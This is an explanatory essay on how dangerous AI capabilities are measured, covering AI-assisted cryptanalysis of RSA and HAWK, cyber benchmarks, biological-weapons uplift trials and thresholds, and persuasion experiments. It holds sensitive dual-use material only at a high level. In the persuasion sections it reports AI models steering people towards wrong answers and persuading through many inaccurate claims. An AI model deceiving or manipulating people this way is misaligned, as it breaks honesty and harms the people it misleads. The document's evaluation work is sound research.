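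A system can give contradictory answers and still outperform humans. Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. The engine rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a real game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. When it searched eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but some remained.

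Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster who derives every probability from one mistaken theory of the economy will never contradict himself. Developers could also train a system to give consistent answers without making them more accurate. For forecasts about the distant future, consistency checks may be the only test available, but very different forecasts can pass them. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than by 2050, so a system that answers 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100 passes, and so does one that answers 20% and 50%.

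## Hacking and code-breaking, where an attack works or fails

An attempt to break a code can be scored within hours, because the attacker either recovers the secret key or doesn't, while a forecast for the year 2100 may never be scored. This skill is dangerous in itself, unlike skill at chess or at predicting hurricanes, and AI companies test for it under their safety frameworks to decide what safeguards a model needs.

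### Factoring RSA numbers

The encryption method RSA relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 53 and 61, the public number is 53 × 61 = 3,233. Someone who sees only 3,233 and tries the primes in order needs 16 divisions to find that 53 divides it, but confirming that 53 and 61 are the right primes takes one multiplication. The numbers that protect real messages have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor them in a realistic time on ordinary computers.

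In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out that anyone could confirm this with one division, even though Lu had said almost nothing about his method except that it involved pencil and paper. He seems not to have used AI, though Cognition's AI system gave conflicting accounts.

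Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the next record by factoring the 270-digit RSA-896 with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints both factors, which end in 919 and 489. Since 919 × 489 = 449,391, their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can check the other digits in an instant.

Multiplying the factors confirms that they are correct but doesn't show how much Claude contributed. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 processors running for ten days, so some of the success was due to hardware. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the year's records faster engineering rather than a mathematical advance, and estimates that RSA-2048, a challenge number of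 the size in common use, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896.

In late November a rumour spread that Claude had broken RSA-2048. *Claude n'a pas cassé le chiffrement RSA-2048* (Rakt, 2026) reports that the rumour was false. A true claim of this kind would be easy to prove by publishing the factors, but the lack of published factors doesn't prove that nobody has them.

### The attack on HAWK

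Anyone who built a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is choosing new methods for digital signatures, which let people confirm that a message or website is genuine. The owner signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. Experts had reviewed one candidate, HAWK, for two years when Anthropic published an attack on it on 28 July 2026. The attack computes HAWK's secret key from the public key, which lets an attacker forge signatures.

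Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, found most of the attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mainly helped manage the project. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

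Anthropic describes the attack as effectively halving HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a scheme with 64 bits of security takes about 2^64 steps to break. Each bit doubles the work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers provided as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. For the two full-size versions, Straznickas and Weis calculate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the work fell from 2^150 steps to at most 2^108 and from 2^288 to at most 2^182. Their less rigorous estimates are 2^81 and 2^147, which would bring the number of bits close to half the original.

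An outsider can check the attack on HAWK-256 without understanding it. Anthropic released the attack program, which takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The outsider creates a new key pair with HAWK's official software and gives the program only the public key. When the program returns a secret key, the outsider signs a message with it and checks whether the official software accepts the signature.

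Straznickas and Weis did this for two public keys, and every attempt succeeded. Two runs on the same public key returned different secret keys, and both produced valid signatures. A tester who compared these keys with the original secret key would have marked at least one wrong.

Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme after about 17 hours. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had more than 17 hours to study it. They also had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack works.

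Nobody can run the attack on the full-size versions. Straznickas and Weis ran it on a test version half the size of HAWK-256 in 8.6 minutes on one processor core. On HAWK-256, it takes 96 cores almost four hours, or about 2,500 times as much computing. Doubling the size again would require far more. The estimates for the full-size versions therefore depend on a mathematical proof and a model of how much computing the attack needs, both of which experts have to check.

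### Attacks that nobody can run

On the same day, Anthropic published a second result by Mythos Preview, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened version scrambles a message in seven rounds instead of the full ten. Anthropic says the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But it would still take 2^89 operations, as the cryptographer Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), so nobody can test the speedup by running the attack. Green calls the HAWK result "extremely easy" to verify but says it isn't clear how real the AES speedup is.

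Claude took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. Anthropic is much more confident about a later attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because that attack recovers a randomly chosen key in under an hour on a desktop computer.

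A small experiment can also expose a false claim. In June 2026 four human researchers proposed an attack that would have damaged HAWK far more than Claude's did, if four unproven assumptions were true. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes modelling much of it in two days with AI help. The doubtful part succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice as large. Those 51 failures are weak evidence, because there would be about a 70% chance of seeing them even if the success rate were unchanged. Stronger evidence came from a quantity related to the number of attempts an attacker needs, which grew about 360-fold when the size doubled. The researchers' claim implied that the number of attempts would grow only about eightfold. They have since acknowledged the mistake.

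### How close people were to breaking HAWK

The successful attack shows that Claude found something the reviewers had missed, but not that it is better at code-breaking than the best humans. The best experts may not have spent the two years of review trying to break HAWK, and NIST had advanced the scheme to a third round only that May.

Most of what Claude's attack needed was already known. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that one missing piece of information would be enough to halve the scheme's security bits, and Claude found a way to get it. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted a weaker attack in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. Both attacks turn the search for the key into a standard problem that gets much harder as its size grows. For HAWK-512, earlier work had put that size at 513. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced it to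 385, and Claude reduced it to 257. Mureau and Pellet-Mary are unlikely to have done their work in two days, so humans were probably about to weaken HAWK anyway, though not as badly.

Saarinen reports that Cong Ling, one of the four researchers behind the failed attack, wrote to other cryptographers that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis" and that AI had twice outpaced his own team. One famous success isn't enough to establish that AI is better. A fairer comparison would give AI systems and leading cryptographers the same unbroken schemes and equal time, and would count failures as well as successes. Some of the material could come from CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic and three universities built for testing AI systems.

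### Scoring a break-in

Hacking usually exploits mistakes in software rather than weaknesses in codes, but evaluators can often score it as objectively as code-breaking. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they hide a string of characters in a computer system, and the AI model passes if it breaks in and returns the string, which is practically impossible to guess. In other tests, the model must use a known flaw to crash a program. A crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, which shows that the model used the intended flaw. A model that found a different, genuine flaw would fail.

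Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must complete a long series of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one that imitates a 32-step attack on a company. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. The first result below also comes from that article, and the others come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence up to June.

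| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level challenges | Returning the hidden string | Mythos Preview: 73% |
| CyberGym, with 1,507 old flaws | Crashing the flawed program but not the repaired one | Claude Opus 4.6: 74% |
| SCONE-Bench, with 405 programs that handle digital money | Exploiting the program in a simulation | Mythos Preview: every one tested |
| "Cooling Tower", another AISI range | Completing the whole attack | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; other models: none |
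| CyScenarioBench, multi-step attacks | Completing the whole task | Mythos 5: 36.7%; Mythos Preview: 29.2%; Claude Opus 4.8: 16.6% |

Scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of single tries has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 independent tries. AISI reports the average for a single attempt, while OpenAI allows 12 attempts in its own capture-the-flag tests. The 12-attempt score is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the single-attempt score is more relevant if the first failure would alert the defenders.

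The highest possible score isn't always known either. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of programs through 898 real flaws, but estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws make this possible. A model that succeeded on 450 would score 50% out of all the flaws, but about 77% out of the usable ones if 65% were usable. The test also relies partly on judgment, because an AI judge decides whether the model used the intended flaw.

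### Why finding flaws is harder to score

Epoch AI combined about fifteen of these tests into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% interval is three to 13 months, so there was clearly a jump, though its size is uncertain. Some earlier comparisons missed it because they used a weaker preliminary version of the model, or tests on which several models already scored close to the maximum.

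These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws it already knows about. Epoch AI found it much harder to say whether Mythos Preview was better at discovering new ones. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage to a programme for finding flaws in important software. If organizations searched three times as hard, they might well have found many more flaws even with an older model.

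Even counting reported flaws requires someone to confirm that each one is real. A working exploit is a good way to confirm this, which may be why Cloudflare and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, saw few false alarms from Mythos Preview. If the model can't produce an exploit, the flaw may still be real, so a programmer has to study the code.

Then someone must judge how serious the flaw is. This depends on who uses the program and what else an attacker could reach, so experts can disagree. A flaw's rating can also change when someone finds another flaw that can be combined with it. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview combined minor flaws into serious attacks.

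The hardest part is estimating what people or older tools would have found anyway. In curl, which several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Those tools had already removed the easy flaws, so a much better model should have stood out, but only if serious flaws remained, and nobody knows how many did. Unlike an exploit test, a search of real software has no fixed list of flaws, so testers can't calculate what share the model found.

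To tell whether better results come from a better model or a bigger budget, testers could give an old and a new model the same code and the same amount of money, then have programmers confirm the results without knowing which model produced them. This test would not show what human experts would have found with that money. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. The clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

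### From test networks to defended ones

A model that takes over a simulated network can carry out a long attack by itself, but it may not be able to do the same to a bank. AISI's simulated networks have no security staff who respond to an intrusion, and a model loses no points for setting off alarms, according to passages from AISI's paper in Hacker News' *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The networks are also much simpler than a real company's. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Sceptics add that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several tests, was released without causing a catastrophe.

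Others think the test results are enough to justify alarm. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that governments should treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Criminals can attack poorly defended hospitals or small businesses instead of banks, and the simulated networks may resemble those targets fairly well. One commenter on Hacker News estimated that fully taking over AISI's simulated company network costs about $10,000, which many criminals could afford. Epoch AI also expects that wide access to such models would force organizations to fix flaws much faster.

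The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of safety, because defenders were repairing flaws at the same time and some victims may not know they were attacked. But success on an undefended range is also weak evidence that a model could break into defended targets. Evaluators could get better evidence by adding a human security team to the range and ending the attempt when the team shuts the model out. The result would depend on the team's skill, so evaluators would need to report success rates against several teams and compare them with those of human attackers facing the same defences.

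## Biological weapons, where the decisive test cannot be run

Evaluators can let an AI model attack a test network and see whether it gets in. The equivalent test for biological weapons would be to have someone make one with the model's help. Whether a plan would produce a working weapon is a matter of fact, but finding out would be a crime and could start an epidemic. Evaluators therefore rely on proxy tests of harmless abilities, and on experts who judge how far those abilities would get someone towards a weapon.

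Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe how their organization moved from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities. The second question is about what people could do with the model, and each kind of test provides only part of the answer.

| Test | What it measures | Assumption needed for a conclusion about weapons |
|---|---|---|
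| Written exam in virology | How often a model gives the right answer | Someone could put the answers into practice |
| Expert review | How useful and feasible specialists think a model's plans are | Specialists can recognize a workable plan without trying it |
| Harmless design task | How well a model's predictions and designs match real measurements | The skill carries over to dangerous organisms |
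| Randomized trial | Whether people complete harmless laboratory work more often with AI | The work and the people resemble a real project and real attackers |

### From exams to harmless experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test is a multiple-choice exam with questions about images. Experts average 22.1% on it. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to a small set of vetted organizations in September 2026, scored 58%, according to Anthropic's system card, the safety report released with the model. That is far above the expert average, but the exam doesn't test laboratory work, which the experts can also do. Small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version of the exam software but trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one.

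Another automated test asks a model for DNA designs that would get past the safety screening at companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may fail some designs that would work and pass some that wouldn't, and plans to drop the test. Evaluators could settle such doubts about software by running the program, but nobody should build these designs to check whether they work.

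Expert review covers more of the process. Specialists worked with a version of Mythos 5.1 whose safeguards Anthropic had removed, and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights few experts could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

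With so few reviewers, one person's opinion can change the result. The ratings also depend on how well the reviewer uses the model. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. A plan that an expert rates as feasible after correcting it may therefore be of little use to a novice.

Harmless design tasks depend much less on opinion. In one, Dyno Therapeutics supplies RNA sequences with scores from an experiment, and the model must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 roughly matched the best of them, and one of its eight attempts beat them all on prediction. The data are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorized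 the answers. But the people had only two to three hours, so the result doesn't show what they could have done in a month.

Anthropic calls this ability necessary but insufficient for designing novel biological sequences. A model that did badly on the task would probably be poor at designing dangerous sequences, but one that did well might still be unable to plan the rest of a weapons project.

### A randomized trial with 153 novices

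*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted a series of tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants worked alone and without guidance over 39 four-hour sessions.

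Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 77 people in the AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant and did not favor the AI group. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. With five finishers in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, or 17%, to reach the usual 5% significance level on the test Hong and colleagues used. Even with 12 finishers in the AI group, 2.4 times the internet group's rate, the difference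 would not have been significant.

The trial also had limited power to detect a real effect. In the internet group, the odds of finishing were 5 to 71. If AI doubled those odds, 12.3% of the AI group would be expected to finish, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. If AI tripled the odds, 17.4% would be expected to finish, and the trial would still miss the effect about 27% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

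Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted 12.0% without AI and 27.0% with it. Both groups overestimated how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them, which is a reason to be careful with expert guesses about how much a model would help an attacker.

The secondary results look better for AI, which had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, with the largest gain in growing cells.

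| Growing cells | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Those who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The second comparison excludes people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and compared the groups on each one. A larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The team also pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after seeing the low completion rates. It estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together,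 the results fit a modest benefit better than none and make a very large average benefit unlikely for these novices and these models.

Participants' opinions of AI were a poor guide to how much it helped. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice them.

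### What the trial implies about attackers

A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. It would be easier in other ways, because an attacker could take more than eight weeks, work with others and get more practice with AI than the trial's four hours of training. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the completion rates are not estimates of an attacker's chances.

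Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they assume that laboratory skill protects the public because people cannot learn it from text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One case shows that this can happen, though not how often. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices with only the internet grew the cells, a task the trial's team had expected to be hard without a mentor. But more than 90% of that group failed to complete the whole core sequence.

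Different proxies can also give different impressions of the same model. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 used exams, expert review and other tests, and the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. The trial, which included Opus 4 among the available models, does not contradict that decision, because its interval was too wide to rule out dangerous help.

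AI models have improved a great deal since the trial. Its participants used models that often got genetic sequences wrong, while a year later Mythos 5.1 matched leading specialists on the RNA task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research by AI agents, up from 52.6% for Fable 5.1. On a protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger biology safeguards. None of these scores can be converted into a completion rate for novices, so only another trial could show how much of the improvement carries over to their work in a laboratory.

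### Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has crossed it, so it treats its recent models as if they had.

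The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. This requires slightly less than superhuman ability, but hardly anyone is qualified to judge whether a model has it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates this threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. A model that made a team's existing experts much faster might therefore stay below the threshold, even if it brought the team closer to a weapon.

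In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold, mainly because the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misrepresented published findings and gave unreliable estimates in laboratory plans.

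In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams used the model to write research reports, some on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and others on rare earths. Graders then scored the reports.

| Evidence on Mythos 5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
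| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model | 15 working days (8.4 for Opus 5.5) |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Recurring weaknesses | Citing literature of only shallow relevance, overestimating how new an idea is |

Doing 15 days of work in 16 hours would be a speedup of about 7.5 times, assuming eight-hour working days. But the 15 days are an estimate, and the participants were guessing how they would have done without the model. The trial with novices shows how unreliable such guesses can be. A comparison group without the model would have given much stronger evidence.

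The low feasibility scores are the best argument for Anthropic's decision. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear how high the scores would have had to be to cross the threshold. Without a number set in advance, the company decides whether the scores are high enough after seeing them, and it may never act if each model scores only slightly higher than the last.

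Mowshowitz also expects a sudden jump at some point, when someone works out how to get around the ways these models fail, and he is "not convinced" that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. Steady progress alone could produce such a jump. Suppose a project has ten independent steps that must all succeed. If the success rate at each step rises from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing the project rises from 3% to 11%. If the rate rises again to 90%, the chance rises to 35%. The second improvement adds three times as much to the chance of success as the first, but a test of individual steps would show them as equal.

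The change could also come from a new way of using a model that has already passed its evaluation. Anthropic found that better tools and instructions partly corrected the weaknesses of Mythos 5.1, but the model still lacked new ideas despite sustained effort. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only the methods Anthropic's testers tried.

### Evidence about a weapon that nobody may build

No expert has made a novel biological weapon under conditions that evaluators could score, so the task has no human baseline. Evaluators can instead set a harmless problem that seems to require the same kind of expertise. In the test for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease.

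The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model had largely closed the expertise gap in this exercise. That is close to the substitution described in the threshold, although these specialists were not necessarily world leaders. All five teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the gap would have been without it. Evaluators could add teams of leading specialists without AI, then test the best plans on real plants. This would check results on the harmless problem, but experts would still have to judge whether designing a weapon is similar enough for those results to apply.

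Real-world misuse provides another kind of evidence. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Such cases suggest that trained people may look for this kind of help, but they don't show whether the help would have worked. An attack could show that, but an evaluation has to be done well before one happens.

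For now, experts can often reject a model's plan by pointing to a definite mistake. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. Other experts can confirm such errors, which makes the errors better evidence than a general impression that a plan wouldn't work. As models stop making these mistakes, reviewers will more often face unfamiliar designs with no obvious flaw, much as the Go commentators did at AlphaGo's move 37, but without a result to show whether their judgment was right. That may be why Anthropic restricted access to the most sensitive biology abilities of Mythos 5 and 5.1 without waiting for proof that either had crossed the threshold.

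## Persuasion measured in randomized experiments

Researchers can measure persuasion by whether listeners change their minds, whatever an expert thinks of the argument. People often list persuasion with the abilities that only experts can judge, because there is no agreed standard for a good argument, but this test doesn't need one. Researchers can also run it safely on thousands of people, which would be impossible for a test involving biological weapons.

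### How an experiment scores a persuader

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it with an AI that argues for it, and then rate it again. Other participants talk to an AI about something unrelated. Suppose the average rating rises from 45 to 56 in the first group and from 45 to 47 in the second. The AI's effect is then 9 points, because ratings would have risen by about 2 points without its arguments.

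A computer randomly assigns people to two groups, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the persuasion. No judge has to understand the arguments, so the method would still work if an AI persuaded people in ways that experts couldn't follow, at least until listeners reached the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points.

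*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while an older version of similar size moved it by 8.6, so such experiments can rank models as well as show that they persuade. Talking with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

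Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects were above 10 points.

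Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots' measured effects are larger, but a voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 on a scale still votes for the other candidate.

### How many people a comparison needs

People's ratings vary widely for reasons unrelated to the persuader. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two persuaders at the usual 5% significance level, they need

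n = 2 × (2.8 × 25 / 2)² = 2 × 35² = 2,450 people per group.

The 2.8 is the same number of standard errors as in the forecasting example. The formula doubles the result because both groups' averages are uncertain.

| Difference to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points (a persuasive AI against no persuasion) | 98 |
| 5 points (an AI against good human persuaders) | 392 |
| 2 points | 2,450 |
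| 0.5 points (a small improvement between models) | 39,200 |

Asking for ratings before the conversation as well as after it reduces the number of people needed. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, correcting for the first removes 64% of the variance, and the required sample falls from 2,450 people to about 880. Even so, a company that wants to detect half-point improvements needs about 14,000 people per group for each comparison.

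### AI against paid and expert persuaders

A fair comparison with humans needs people who are trying hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for steering quiz takers to an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers. They chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% when a human was. The standard deviation was about 20 points, so about 110 people per group was enough to detect this difference, and the study had about 350.

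Claude's lead over the human persuaders was largest when the assigned answer was wrong, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for the humans. But the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, so beating them doesn't show that a model is superhuman at persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The best human persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000, except in the group of randomly chosen workers, where they could win £10.

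| Human persuaders | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours studying the AI and their own results | 9.7 | 4.1 |
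| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way. Writing speed is a real advantage in a live chat, but the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the AI's lead might be smaller against a campaign whose staff can paste in prepared answers.

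The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a partner had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Such an experiment therefore measures how well a model persuades, but provides very little evidence about whether people should listen to it.

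One of the 56 debaters could be as good as the AI even though their average is lower. Each debater held only about 18 conversations. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an average of 18 results has a standard error of almost 6 points, which is more than the AI's lead, so one debater's results are too few to show whether that debater matches the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues instead estimated how much the persuaders in each group differ in ability, and found little variation. Under their model, a new worker or debater would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI.

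That model assumes that skill follows a bell curve, so it could miss a rare talent. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) gives Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions as an example of peak human ability, and nobody has tested an AI against anyone like that. The AI was more persuasive than the experts in this study, in text conversations with strangers. Experienced negotiators might do better, and so might a friend whom the listener already trusts.

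### Lasting effects and real actions

Most of the change in attitudes fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third did. Researchers in the study with debaters surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4).

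A small lasting effect is useful evidence that the first answers were sincere, because people who were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to repeat it months later. Actions are better evidence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

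The canvassers in the debater study came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. In another experiment, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither Claude's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what they gave.

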